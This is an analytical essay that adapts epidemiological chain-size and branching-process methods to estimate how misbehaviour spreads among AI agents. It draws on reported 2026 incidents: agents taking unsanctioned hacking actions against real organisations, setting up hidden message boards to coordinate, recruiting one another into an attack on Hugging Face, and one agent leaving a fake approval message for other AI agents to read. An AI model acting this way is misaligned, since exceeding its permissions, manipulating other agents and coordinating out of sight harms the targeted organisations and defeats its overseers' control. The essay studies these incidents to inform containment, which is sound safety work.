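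Unlike the Hugging Face attack, these runs apparently ended without anyone cutting them short, since Anthropic discovered them in later searches of its transcripts. The internal research model stopped its own attack after it realised that the systems were real. All seven therefore count, at least formally, as complete chains of size one. But they had little opportunity to transmit, because each agent was working alone on a task that gave it no reason to look for others, and other agents were unlikely to come across anything it left on the open internet. The runs belong in the list with a note about this, so that an analyst can leave them out when estimating R.

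### A small chain in a British test

The third well-documented incident happened at UK AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at security challenges in simulated networks. Ten of the attempts led to a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no agent escaped from a sandbox. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across nine attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

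Much of the activity came from one agent that spent a long time trying to get malicious code into a public software project. The incident matters for a list of chains because one agent created a channel between separate test runs that had been given no shared board. It left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found these and used them.

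AISI refers to later agents in the plural. If at least two of the ten runs were such agents, there were between one and eight introductions. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour, so this chain is censored as well.

There may also have been a transmission between models from different companies. According to Noqta, a technology website, the GPT-5.6 Sol run used a GitHub access token that another agent had left exposed. All the other runs with unsanctioned actions were by Mythos 5, so the source was probably an Anthropic model. The claim is second-hand, so it should stay provisional. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which could confirm or refute the claim.

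The Mythos 5 agent also tried to manipulate AI systems outside the test. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that mentions a fake message "left for the next AI agent to read", stating that the malicious code had approval. If a company's coding assistant had believed the message and merged the code, it would have unknowingly helped the attack. Such an assistant should count as a case only if it then manipulated other agents in a similar way. Otherwise it is closer to a tool that the first agent used, like a stolen password. AISI reports that the attempts were unsuccessful, so the list needs no row for a manipulated assistant.

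### One board after another

OpenAI's agents had been building message boards for two months before the attack. The following sequence combines accounts from METR, CyberScoop and *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026).

```
12 May    An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking for a file
13 May    Other agents find such notes and add their own
26 June   An agent with new administrator access finds a board
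 4 July   Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage
 6 July   OpenAI replaces the service, which erases the messages
 8 July   Agents start a new board, then the main one
13 July   Hugging Face locks the attackers out
Later     New agents rediscover the main board
```

This could be one chain that lasted more than two months or several chains in the same place. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes the 8 July agents as re-establishing the board, which implies continuity. OpenAI's technical report covers the May boards in a section on activity before the incident.

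A reasonable test of whether two boards belong to the same chain is whether anything an agent wrote on the earlier board reached an agent on the later one. OpenAI erased the messages on 6 July, which removed the obvious route. The agent that founded the main board didn't even know about the board other agents had started five hours earlier, and its transcript shows that it worked out for itself that agents could exchange messages this way. On this evidence, the two boards of 8 July were new introductions. The agents that returned to the main board after 13 July belong to that board's existing chain, because they could still read its messages.

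Some doubt remains because agents occasionally stored files on outside services, where later ones could have found them. OpenAI has also acknowledged that agents used unsanctioned boards during training from May onwards. If training happened to reward this, later versions of the model could have picked up the habit without reading anything from an earlier agent. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so this is speculation. If it did happen, training would be best treated as a common source, since it would make every new session more likely to start a board by itself.

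The decision hardly affects the estimate of R, since one introduction and three are both tiny next to 1,200 cases. It matters a lot for the rate of introductions, because one introduction in two months and three or more in the same period lead to quite different expectations for the following year.

Another board was on DseWiki, an abandoned German programming wiki where thousands of OpenAI's agents traded answers. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says the activity there began in mid-May, and Fortune (2026) reports that it lasted roughly two months. *Deviant Machines* says the Artifactory users first got internet access on 26 May. If these dates are right, the wiki's first users must have got online some other way, which makes a separate introduction more likely.

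We can't infer the number of agents on the wiki from the number of posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, while Engadget reports more than 15,000 edits. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. On the main Artifactory board, agents sent an average of nearly 60 messages and files each. At that rate, 17,000 posts would mean about 300 agents, far fewer than the thousands reported, so agents evidently behaved very differently on the wiki and the Artifactory board.

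### Agents from different companies

There are few incidents, but putting them all into one calculation would mix agents that differ a great deal, even within one company. In METR's search for users of the main board, 122 of 1,196 transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from an internal research model. Sol agents made up only about 5% of the attackers. If both figures are right, roughly 29% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 62% of the others. The comparison is rough because the two models' agents may not have been running at the same times.

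Models can behave too differently for a pooled R to describe any of them. AISI gave the models it tested the same challenges, and 9 of 43 runs by Mythos 5 led to unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Successive versions of one model can also differ widely. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the incident, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents 2% of the time and GLM 5.3 92% of the time.

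Sorting the chains by company doesn't work either, because a chain may include agents from several companies, as AISI's may. The list should record the model behind each case, so that an analyst can treat models as separate types in the matrix K. Chains can then share an estimate if their models, channels and safeguards are similar. In all three main incidents, the developers or testers had switched off the usual filters against hacking for at least some of the agents. An R estimated from these incidents would therefore apply to security tests of that kind, not to the products that the public uses.

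### The list

Several other reports have too little detail for a complete row. Axios mentions a separate case at OpenAI that the company's testing partner, Irregular, discovered. The OECD's incident monitor lists Meta among the companies whose models left controlled environments, and *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* also covers incidents at Google. These belong on the list with their counts blank until a first-hand account shows how many sessions were involved. Entering each as a single case would be a guess and would push the estimate of R down.

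METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* could supply more rows. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published model assessments, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That suits a list of chains, because the number of introductions in such tests depends on how hard the testers tried. METR warns that the public accounts often contain very little information. When an account mentions only one agent, it may be because no others were involved or because nobody checked.

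The case counts in the table below include the introductions. The attack on Hugging Face is part of the main board's chain. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Date | Introductions | Cases | Evidence of transmission | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Artifactory boards before the wipe | 12 May to 6 July | At least 1 | No count | Good: agents found notes and added their own | OpenAI erased the messages |
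| OpenAI, DseWiki board | Mid-May, for about two months | At least 1 | Thousands | Good: agents traded answers | No clear cause; treat as censored |
| OpenAI, first new board | 8 July | 1 | No count | Good: agents exchanged messages | Main board overtook it |
| OpenAI, main board | From 8 July | 1, or more if some agents would have posted anyway | About 1,200 by 13 July | Good, but with a strong common source | Still in use after 13 July |
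| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Probably 1 | About 700 | Strong: hundreds joined after reading posts | Mass stop on 12 July, lockout on 13 July; censored |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | January | 1 | 1 | None | Apparently without intervention |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Disclosed 30 July | 4 | 4 | None: common-source cluster | Apparently without intervention |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Disclosed 30 July | 1 | 1 | None | Apparently without intervention |
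| Anthropic, internal model | Disclosed 30 July | 1 | 1 | None | The model stopped its attack |
| AISI security test | 25 to 28 July | 1 to 8 | 10 | Good: later agents reused accounts | AISI stopped all runs; censored |
| OpenAI (found by Irregular), Meta, Google | Various | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |

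## Estimate the reproduction number from chain sizes

The estimate of R is the number of cases caused by other cases divided by the total number of cases. Suppose 40 people catch a virus from animals, and the chains they start total 50 cases, including the original 40. The other ten must have caught it from another person. The 50 cases therefore caused ten new ones, which gives an estimated R of 10/50, or 0.2. The reliability of this estimate depends on how chains grow and how many there are.

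### The branching process

Epidemiologists usually model a chain as a branching process. The introduction causes a random number of new cases, possibly zero, and each of those causes a random number of its own. These numbers are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, called the offspring distribution, whose mean is R. The chain ends when a whole round of cases causes no new ones.

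When R is below one, this process gives the familiar mean chain size, μ = 1/(1 − R).

Turned round, this is R = 1 − 1/μ. If n chains contain C cases between them, the observed mean size is C/n, so

estimated R = 1 − n/C

This is the same division as before, because C − n of the cases came from other cases. *Estimating Transmission Potential of H5N1 Viruses Among Humans in Egypt* derives the same formula from a cruder model, in which each person infects either one other person or nobody. The formula uses only the number of cases and the number of introductions, so learning who infected whom through contact tracing doesn't change the estimate.

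The formula is valid only for chains that have finished. Someone who fell ill yesterday has had little time to infect anyone but still counts as a case, so including unfinished chains lowers the estimate. The formula also requires a record of every chain and every case in it.

Finally, the formula assumes that R is below one. It always gives a value below one, because n is at least one, so a result of 0.9 is not by itself evidence that R is below one. If R were above one, the chains that happened to die out would be an unrepresentative sample.

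One chain, however large, isn't enough to estimate R reliably. A chain of ten cases gives an estimate of 0.9 whether R is really 0.9 or is 0.3 and the chain was a fluke. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) make this point in *Comparing methods for estimating R0 from the size distribution* before comparing the ways researchers have estimated R from many chains.

The assumption that cases act independently is doubtful for AI agents. Wu and colleagues warn that repeated contacts, shared causes of failure and a limited supply of agents can all shift the threshold. The simple model is still the place to start, because it shows what the data would have to look like.

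### How often each chain size should occur

The formula for R gives no margin of error. To get one, we need the probability of every possible chain size, which depends on how unevenly cases transmit. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) uses a negative binomial distribution for the number of new cases each case causes, called the offspring distribution. We can picture each case as having its own infectiousness, which varies around an average of R. The dispersion parameter k controls how widely it varies, and the variance of the offspring distribution is R(1 + R/k). As k grows, cases approach equal infectiousness and the offspring distribution approaches a Poisson distribution.

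The probability that a chain has exactly j cases is then

P(size j) = Γ(kj + j − 1) / [Γ(kj) × Γ(j + 1)] × (R/k)^(j−1) / (1 + R/k)^(kj+j−1)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For a whole number m, Γ(m) is (m − 1)!, so Γ(j + 1) is j!.

In a chain of exactly j cases, those cases together cause j − 1 new ones, which is every case except the introduction. The total number of new cases that j cases cause also follows a negative binomial distribution, with mean jR and dispersion kj. The probability that this total equals j − 1 makes up nearly all of the formula.

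We need one correction because the order of the numbers matters. If three cases cause 0, 2 and 0 new cases in that order, the chain stops at the first case. It reaches all three only if the order is 2, 0, 0. If we arrange any j numbers that add up to j − 1 in a circle, exactly one of the j starting points gives an order in which the chain continues to the last case. We therefore divide by j, which turns a Γ(j) in the denominator into Γ(j + 1).

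The result is easy to check for the smallest chains. A chain has one case if the introduction infects nobody, which has probability 1/(1 + R/k)^k. When R is 0.3, this probability is 74% if transmission is perfectly even and 80% if k is 0.36. Uneven transmission produces more isolated cases, more large chains and fewer medium-sized ones.

### Recovering R and k together

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of R and k that make the observed chain sizes most probable. For each candidate pair, the analyst calculates the probability of each chain's size, multiplies the results together, and chooses the pair with the highest product. The best R is 1 − n/C whatever k is, but a computer has to search for the best k because it has no such formula.

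The search works because lists with the same average chain size can distribute their cases quite differently. For example, two lists that each have ten chains and 20 cases both give an R of 0.5. In the first list, every chain has two cases, while in the second, nine chains have one case each and the tenth has eleven. The first list is about 100,000 times as probable under perfectly even transmission as with k at 0.1. The second is about 19 times as probable with k at 0.1 as under perfectly even transmission.

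Although k doesn't affect the best estimate of R, it has a large effect on the uncertainty. The estimate is an average over C cases, so its standard error is roughly

√[R(1 + R/k) / C]

With R at 0.5 and 200 cases, the standard error of the estimate is 0.05 if transmission is even and 0.12 if k is 0.1. Reducing the second figure to 0.05 would take six times as many cases. An analyst who wrongly assumes even transmission will therefore report an interval that is much too narrow.

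The square-root formula is only a rough guide and works poorly for short lists of chains. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith instead use an interval containing every value of R that, with some value of k, fits the data nearly as well as the best pair of R and k. This interval can extend above one, even though the estimate itself can't.

In Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's simulations, the estimate of R was too low on average, and the bias grew as the lists got shorter or transmission got more uneven. This happens because 1 − 1/μ rises more slowly as the mean chain size μ grows. If the true mean is 2, observing 1.5 lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.33, while observing 2.5 raises it only to 0.60. They found the bias small enough, compared with random error, that correcting it would rarely be worthwhile. A list with no transmission also provides no information about k.

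### The rare large chains decide the estimate

When R is close to one, most of the chains in a list contribute little to the estimate of R. Under even transmission, 41% of chains have a single case if R is 0.9 and 37% do if R is 0.99, a difference that would take several hundred chains to detect. The mean chain size differs much more, rising from 10 cases at an R of 0.9 to 100 at 0.99.

The difference comes almost entirely from chains that an investigator would rarely see. When R is 0.99, about one chain in 60 has more than 1,000 cases, and these chains contain roughly three quarters of all cases. When R is 0.9, about one chain in 100,000 is that large.

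Suppose a developer has recorded 20 chains and the true R is 0.99. There is about a 70% chance that none of the chains has more than 1,000 cases. Chains below that size average about 25 cases, which corresponds to an R of 0.96. That is only 0.03 too low, but it implies a quarter as many cases per introduction as the true R.

Canada recorded 274 measles cases in 49 chains between 1998 and 2001, and one chain had 155 cases. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimate R at 0.82, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 1.13. Without the 155-case chain, the formula would have given 0.60. In the United States, 336 cases in 165 chains between 1997 and 1999 gave 0.51, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.65. The largest American chain had 33 cases. These estimates don't establish that measles spread more easily in Canada, because the intervals overlap and most of the gap between the estimates depends on a single outbreak.

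Dropping the chain of 155 as an outlier would be a mistake, because a branching process near the threshold occasionally produces large chains. Treating 0.82 as a precise measurement would also be a mistake.

### Monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo

The detailed monkeypox surveillance of 1980 to 1984 is a good test of the method. Field teams found 209 cases in 125 clusters (groups of cases close together in time and place). They judged that 19 of the clusters contained more than one person infected by an animal. Counting each animal infection as the start of its own chain gives 147 chains, so R is 1 − 147/209, or 0.30.

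Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith compared the results from chain sizes with those from contact tracing of the same cases.

| | R (95% interval) | k (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain sizes | 0.30 (0.21–0.42) | 0.36 (0.14–2.57) |
| Contact tracing | 0.30 (0.21–0.42) | 0.33 (0.17–0.75) |

Tracing who infected whom added nothing to the estimate of R but a lot to the estimate of k. It can rule out fairly even transmission, which chain sizes alone can't. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith conclude that monkeypox could have become endemic in people only if the population changed significantly or the virus adapted. That seems fair for the conditions of the early 1980s, because the whole interval for R lies well below one.

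Every version of the model predicted more long chains than the teams found, and no observed chain had more than six cases. Perhaps chains ended because no one was left to infect within the household, but the data were too sparse to tell.

#### When a chain is suspiciously large

Health officials often want to know whether one big outbreak means that a disease has changed. With the fitted values of R and k, there is a 95% chance that the largest of 100 chains has fewer than 17 cases, and a 99.9% chance that it has fewer than 31. If transmission were even and R were the same, these limits would be 10 and 16. An analyst who ignored k would therefore see a chain of 20 cases as near-certain proof that the disease had changed, while an analyst who had estimated k would see it only as a reason to look more closely.

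The wrong k also wastes investigators' time. Suppose they investigate any chain so large that its probability under the model is less than one in a thousand. If they assume even transmission, they will investigate about five times as many ordinary chains as they would with the fitted k. A developer that set an alarm on the number of agents in an incident would face the same problem.

#### What happens when the introductions are wrong

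Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith also tried ignoring the extra introductions and treating each of the 125 clusters as one chain. Their estimate of R rose to 0.40. Transmission also looked more even than it was, because many isolated cases were counted as part of larger chains.

The exact division of a cluster into chains matters less. A cluster of four cases with two introductions could be two chains of two, or a chain of three and an isolated case. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith add up the probabilities of all possible divisions instead of choosing one. The division affects the estimate of k but not R, because the number of introductions is fixed. *Evaluating Transmission Heterogeneity and Super-Spreading Event of COVID-19* uses this approach for an outbreak in Tianjin, China, alongside an algorithm that estimates the hidden chain sizes.

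Investigators identified an imported case in only 64% of the American measles clusters. An earlier analysis set R equal to the share of cases not known to be imported, so it in effect counted unidentified imported cases as local infections. It estimated R at 0.68, whereas Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith got 0.51 from the same data.

#### Chains identified from genomes

In *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution*, Tran-Kiem and Bedford (2023) later extended the method to work without interviews by grouping infections with identical virus genomes. If p is the probability that a newly infected person's virus has the same genome as the source's, each case causes an average of pR cases with the same genome. The size distribution of these groups then has the same form as before, with pR in place of R. The analyst has to supply p and the share of infections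 that laboratories sequenced.

For MERS, 174 genomes fell into 140 groups of identical sequences. Using those numbers in 1 − n/C would give an R of 0.20. After allowing for mutation and for infections without a genome, Tran-Kiem and Bedford estimate R at 0.57 (0.46–0.70) and k at 0.14 (0.04–0.46). The method works up to an R of 1/p, where each infection leads, on average, to one more with an identical genome. Above that, the estimate stays at 1/p.

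A similar method might work for AI agents whose transcripts are missing, using a distinctive script or phrase in place of a genome. But p could be low. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that assistants summarised, paraphrased or dropped parts of the attack text when they stored it and wrote it out again. Two unrelated sessions of the same model might also produce the same phrase, a coincidence that would be rare with virus genomes.

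### The formula applied to AI incidents

The following estimates use the list of chains from the previous section and only illustrate the method.

| How the analyst reads the record | Chains | Cases | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven runs, all independent | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| The same runs, with the four by Opus 4.7 as one chain | 4 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Seven independent runs, plus OpenAI's main message board as one chain | 8 | 1,207 | 0.99 |

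The arithmetic is simple in every row, but the estimate ranges from zero almost to the threshold depending on how we decide which sessions belong to one chain and which chains belong in one calculation.

#### Classification

The evidence favours zero over 0.43, since Anthropic found that the four Opus 4.7 agents had each worked alone on the same exercise.

The mistaken estimate is also sensitive to a single missing case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered six of the seven runs, because the company didn't find the January run by Opus 4.6 until August. With those six runs and the same error, the estimate would have been 0.50. Adding the seventh run, an isolated case, lowers it to 0.43.

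OpenAI's board is harder to classify. If a tenth of its 1,200 users would have posted even on an empty board, they would count as 120 introductions, and the estimate in the last row would fall from 0.99 to 0.89. If half would have, the estimate would fall to 0.50. Nobody has measured that share, so the board alone is consistent with almost any value of R below one.

The British test has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its ten cases included between one and eight introductions, which would put R anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9.

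#### Pooling

The 0.99 comes almost entirely from one chain. Leaving out Anthropic's seven runs would change the estimate only from 0.993 to 0.999, which is what any single chain of 1,200 cases would give. The formula weights every case equally, so seven contained incidents barely affect the estimate when another chain is this large.

That chain doesn't meet the conditions either, because agents were still using the board after 13 July. METR recorded its early growth, which is probably more informative about R than the final total, as with the computer worm.

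Pooling also assumes that all eight chains come from one process, which is hard to believe here. If R were 0.99 and transmission were even, the chance that seven given introductions would all influence nobody would be about one in a thousand. The maximum likelihood fit therefore requires extremely uneven transmission, with k at about 0.025, so that about nine sessions in ten influence nobody and a very few influence a great many.

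The fitted k would mostly reflect the difference between the two test environments, because OpenAI's agents shared a service through which they could reach one another, while Anthropic's agents each worked alone. Someone who saw only that value of k might instead look for unusually persuasive agents.

Estimating R separately for sessions that share a channel, and leaving out isolated runs, would be more defensible. The monkeypox estimate rested on 147 chains, but for agents with a shared channel, the public record has usable case counts for only two separate chains, the main board and the British test. Neither had died out by itself when its cases were counted.

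## Test whether contained incidents rule out a value above one

Chains can die out by luck even when R is above one, so the containment of every attempt so far doesn't prove that R is below one. In the earlier example with R at 1.2, two introductions in three died out. A run of contained incidents is strong evidence that R is below one only if so many chains would have been unlikely to die out with R above one, and only if they ended without anyone stopping them.

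### How often a chain dies out when R is above one

Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be the chances that a case causes no new cases, one, two and so on. The generating function of the number of new cases is

g(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + …

Suppose each new case starts a line of transmission that dies out with probability s, independently of the others. Two lines both die out with probability s², three with probability s³, so g(s) is the chance that every line from one case dies out. The earlier equation for R at 1.2, q = 0.4 + 0.6q², is one example of the general rule for the extinction probability:

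q = g(q)

The number one always solves this equation, because the probabilities add up to one. When R is above one there is also a smaller solution, and *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* defines q as the smallest solution that isn't negative. The smallest solution is the right one because the chance that the chain has ended rises toward it with each round. The chance that the introduction causes no new cases is g(0), the chance that the chain is over by the second round is g(g(0)), and each later round applies g once more.

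With R at 1.5 and evenly shared transmission, g(s) is e^(−1.5(1−s)). The chance that a chain has ended by each successive generation is 0.22, 0.31, 0.36 and 0.38, levelling off at q, which is about 0.42. With k at 0.1, g(s) is (1 + 15(1−s))^(−0.1), and the chance starts at 0.76 and levels off at about 0.93. Each case still causes 1.5 new cases on average, but about three in four cause none and the rest cause an average of six each, so most chains end before they reach a case that would make them grow.

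Now suppose that a developer has recorded ten chains and that all ten died out by themselves. The chance of this is q¹⁰.

| R | Transmission | q | Chance that all ten die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Even | 0.69 | 2% |
| 1.2 | k = 0.1 | 0.97 | 72% |
| 1.5 | Even | 0.42 | 0.016% |
| 1.5 | k = 0.1 | 0.93 | 50% |
| 2 | Even | 0.20 | About 1 in 8 million |
| 2 | k = 0.1 | 0.89 | 31% |

If R were below one, all ten chains would be certain to die out. Under even transmission, their extinction favours an R below one over an R of 1.5 by about 6,000 to one. With k at 0.1, the ratio is only two to one, and the developer would need about 125 extinct chains to match the evidence from ten under even transmission.

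A k of 0.1 is within the range estimated for past outbreaks. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* estimates k for 16 sets of outbreak data, with values from 0.03 for MERS to 0.85 for one set of COVID-19 data. Nobody has measured k for AI agents, but the large influence of one coordinator in the Hugging Face attack suggests it could be small.

Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass between people, is an example. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* (Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) used an R of 2.12 from an Argentine outbreak and a fitted k of 0.316. In its model, more than 70% of outbreaks that start with one person die out within 120 days without any control measures. With even transmission, the same R would give a q of only 0.17. At 70%, three introductions in a row would all die out about a third of the time, and a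 health ministry that had seen only those three might well conclude that the virus couldn't sustain itself.

A long enough record of contained incidents can rule out an R above one. All 147 monkeypox chains in the Congolese data from the 1980s died out. With k at the fitted value of 0.36, the chance of all of them dying out would have been less than one in a thousand even if R had been only 1.1.

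The strength of the evidence also depends on which agents start the chains. In the earlier example of coordinators and workers, suppose that each worker case causes an average of 0.3 new coordinator cases instead of 0.1, which raises R to 1.1. Each type has its own extinction probability, q, and *Computing total progeny distributions of multi-type Galton–Watson processes* (Okada and Nishiura, 2026) shows how to solve for them together. If transmission is otherwise even within each type, q is 0.74 for a chain that starts with a coordinator and 0.91 for one that starts with a worker. Ten chains that start with coordinators all die out about 5% of the time, compared with 38% for ten that start with workers. A record made up mostly of incidents that began with minor agents is therefore weaker evidence against an R above one than its length suggests.

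### Extinct chains look the same on both sides of the threshold

One might hope that the chains themselves would show whether they had died out by luck, for instance by being unusually large. They don't.

Suppose R is 1.5, transmission is even, and an investigator sees only the chains that died out. An introduction that caused five new cases seldom appears among them, because all five lines had to die out. One that caused no new cases always appears. Among the extinct chains, the chance that the introduction caused j new cases is

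p_j × q^j / q

For a Poisson distribution with mean R, this is another Poisson distribution with mean Rq, which here is 1.5 × 0.42, or about 0.63. The same is true of every later case in the chain, so the extinct chains look exactly like chains from a process with an R of 0.63. *Critical behavior of two-choice rules* (2023), a mathematical paper on random networks, includes a proof. The formula 1 − n/C would give about 0.63 here however many extinct chains the investigator collected.

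Waxman and Nouvellet (2019), in *Sub- or supercritical transmissibilities in a finite disease outbreak*, give the version for uneven transmission:

lower R = q^(1 + 1/k) × higher R

With k at 0.1, outbreaks that die out when R is 1.5 look like outbreaks with an R of 0.69. The match covers their sizes, their durations and who infected whom, so even complete contact tracing of the extinct chains wouldn't separate the two values. *Supercritical general branching processes conditioned on extinction are subcritical* (2007) extends the result to processes in which individuals live for different lengths of time and reproduce at different ages.

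Pneumonic plague is a real example, with many small outbreaks and only one documented major epidemic. In *Estimating the transmission potential of supercritical processes*, Nishiura, Yan and colleagues (2012) assumed that R was above one and fitted the sizes of the small outbreaks. With k at 1, they estimated R at 1.16, with a 95% interval of 0.97 to 1.38. When k is 1, the reciprocal of R fits those sizes equally well, so R could also have been 0.86. They chose the higher value as the cautious reading, because the absence of a major epidemic doesn't guarantee that R is below one.

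Only the fact that the chains died out separates the two values. Okada and Nishiura show that the full likelihood of the data equals the likelihood given extinction, multiplied by the extinction probability q once for every chain. For plague with k at 1, q is 1/1.16 at the higher value, so each extinct outbreak favours 0.86 over 1.16 by a factor of 1.16, and ten of them favour it by a factor of 4.4. An analyst should use the full likelihood if the list includes every chain, whether or not it took off. If the list could only ever have included chains that died out, the factor of q disappears and the data can't separate the two values.

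Waxman and Nouvellet also point out that, counterintuitively, R is more likely to be above 2 after an outbreak of one case than after an outbreak of ten, if that one extinct outbreak is the only evidence. One isolated case provides very little information about R, because a disease with a high R usually either dies out at once or keeps spreading. For the same reason, such a disease seldom produces an outbreak that reaches ten cases and then stops.

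### Seven runs with no onward case

Anthropic's incidents are seven isolated cases, each a run by a single agent with no transmission. Knowing that all seven were isolated is more informative than knowing only that seven chains died out, because it excludes chains that spread a little before they ended.

The chance that one case causes no new cases is g(0), which is e^(−R) under even transmission. The chance that none of seven independent runs causes a new case is e^(−7R). This falls to 5% when R is about 0.43, which is therefore the upper limit at 95% confidence. With k at 0.1, the chance for all seven runs is (1 + 10R)^(−0.7), which doesn't fall to 5% until R is about 7.

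The table also gives the limits if the four Opus 4.7 runs, a common-source cluster, count as one observation.

| Transmission | Upper limit on R, seven runs | Upper limit on R, Opus 4.7 counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| k = 1 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| k = 0.36, as for monkeypox | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| k = 0.1 | 7.1 | 179 |

A limit of 179 is too high to be useful. Even on the generous count, the seven runs exclude an R of one only if k is above about 0.28, and we can't estimate k from these runs because none of them led to transmission.

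The 0.43 in the table matches the estimate of 0.43 in the previous section only by coincidence. The earlier figure was 3/7 and came from wrongly treating the four Opus 4.7 runs as one chain. The figure in the table is ln(20)/7, and ln(20) is very close to 3.

A more basic objection to all these limits is that each of the seven agents worked alone. An agent that can't reach any other agent has an R of zero, however persuasive it is and however willing other agents would be to follow it. The seven runs therefore provide no evidence about what the same agents would do on a shared message board.

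Replaying the incidents could produce better evidence. Anthropic has already restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing what the models had read. The internal research model stopped its own attack in the original run but continued it in most of the replays. A session's recorded ending can therefore be a matter of luck. Replays in a properly sealed environment, with a channel to other agents added, would give an analyst many draws from the offspring distribution instead of seven zeros.

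### Chains that people stopped

The calculations so far apply to chains that died out by themselves. Waxman and Nouvellet restrict their method to outbreaks that ended without intervention, so the British test and the attack on Hugging Face don't qualify.

It would be wasteful to discard these chains, and misleading, because people tend to stop the chains that are growing. The better course is to record a stopped chain as "at least this large". If people stopped a chain when it had x cases, its contribution to the likelihood is

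P(size ≥ x) = 1 − P(size 1) − P(size 2) − … − P(size x − 1)

The probabilities on the right come from the size formula in the previous section. When R is above one, the result includes the chance 1 − q that the chain never ends.

To illustrate the difference with the British test, suppose that its ten cases formed one chain from a single introduction and that transmission was even.

| R | Chance of exactly ten cases | Chance of at least ten cases |
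|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 60% |

The chain favours 0.9 over 1.5 by about four to one if the analyst records it as finished, but it favours 1.5 by about three to one if the analyst records it as stopped.

The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence in the same direction. Under even transmission, a chain reaches at least 700 cases in about one in 13,000 introductions if R is 0.9, and in 58% of them if R is 1.5. With k at 0.1, the figures are about one in 400 and 7%. This doesn't prove that R was above one, since the attack is on the list partly because it grew so large, and some agents might have reached Hugging Face independently. But it would be wrong to count the attack as evidence for an R below one just because it ended.

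The attack was probably slowing when it stopped, but this does little to rule out an R above one, because any chain slows when it runs out of agents to recruit. A branching process assumes an endless supply of agents, so a chain that ends for lack of recruits could still have had an R well above one in its early rounds.

Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020) used the "at least" method for unfinished outbreaks in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*. On 27 February 2020, outbreaks were still in progress in 36 of the 43 countries they analysed, and those 36 countries had 2,788 of the 2,816 cases. When they assumed even transmission, they estimated R at between 0.95 and 1.2. When they estimated k as well, k was between 0.04 and 0.2 and R was between 1.4 and 12. The uneven model fitted much better, so assuming even transmission would have made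 COVID-19 appear to be barely at the threshold.

The upper figure of 12 means little, because it is close to the limit of 13.5 that Endo and colleagues built into their starting assumptions. When a chain is stopped, we know only that it would have grown to at least its observed size. A higher R always makes that more likely, so stopped chains can set a lower bound on R but not an upper one. Only chains that ended by themselves can set an upper bound, and the AI record has few of those apart from isolated runs.

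An analyst also needs a rule for deciding when a chain has ended. Endo and colleagues treated an outbreak as over after seven days without a new case, and *Dining-Out Behavior as a Proxy for the Superspreading Potential of SARS-CoV-2 Infections* uses eleven days. These periods make sense for a virus with a known interval between infections. A fixed number of days doesn't work for AI agents because, under behaviour passing, a case lasts as long as other sessions can read what it left behind.

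### R with the safeguards and R without them

Whether a chain counts as stopped depends partly on which R the analyst is estimating. Suppose automatic monitors end every misbehaving session after about an hour, and a chain dies out while they are running. The chain is complete for estimating R with monitors, because they are part of the conditions, but its size is only a minimum for what it would have reached without them.

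A single emergency shutdown needs different treatment because it ends a chain without having lowered R beforehand. A record of successful shutdowns therefore mainly measures how fast people respond. Suppose R is 2 and a team always switches everything off after four rounds of transmission. The average chain then has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, or 31 cases. If agents become twice as fast and the team doesn't, eight rounds fit into the same time and the average chain has 511 cases. Both incidents would be recorded as contained, even though R is 2 in both.

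In the Andes virus model of Marziano and colleagues, an isolated person infects nobody, so isolating half of all cases from the start halves R from 2.12 to 1.06. With slightly more than half isolated, over 90% of outbreaks die out within four months. An excellent record in a country with such a programme would therefore be little evidence of how the virus would spread in a country without one. To keep a 95% chance of fewer than 50 cases in four months, health services must isolate a little over half of all cases if they start at once, and 80% if they start 30 days late.

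The agents in Anthropic's seven runs had none of the usual filters against hacking. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and those in the automatic mode of its coding tool would have blocked two. A filter that blocks the first forbidden act prevents an introduction but does not change R. R falls only if the filter also stops sessions from joining an activity that others have begun, or shortens the time they have to influence others.

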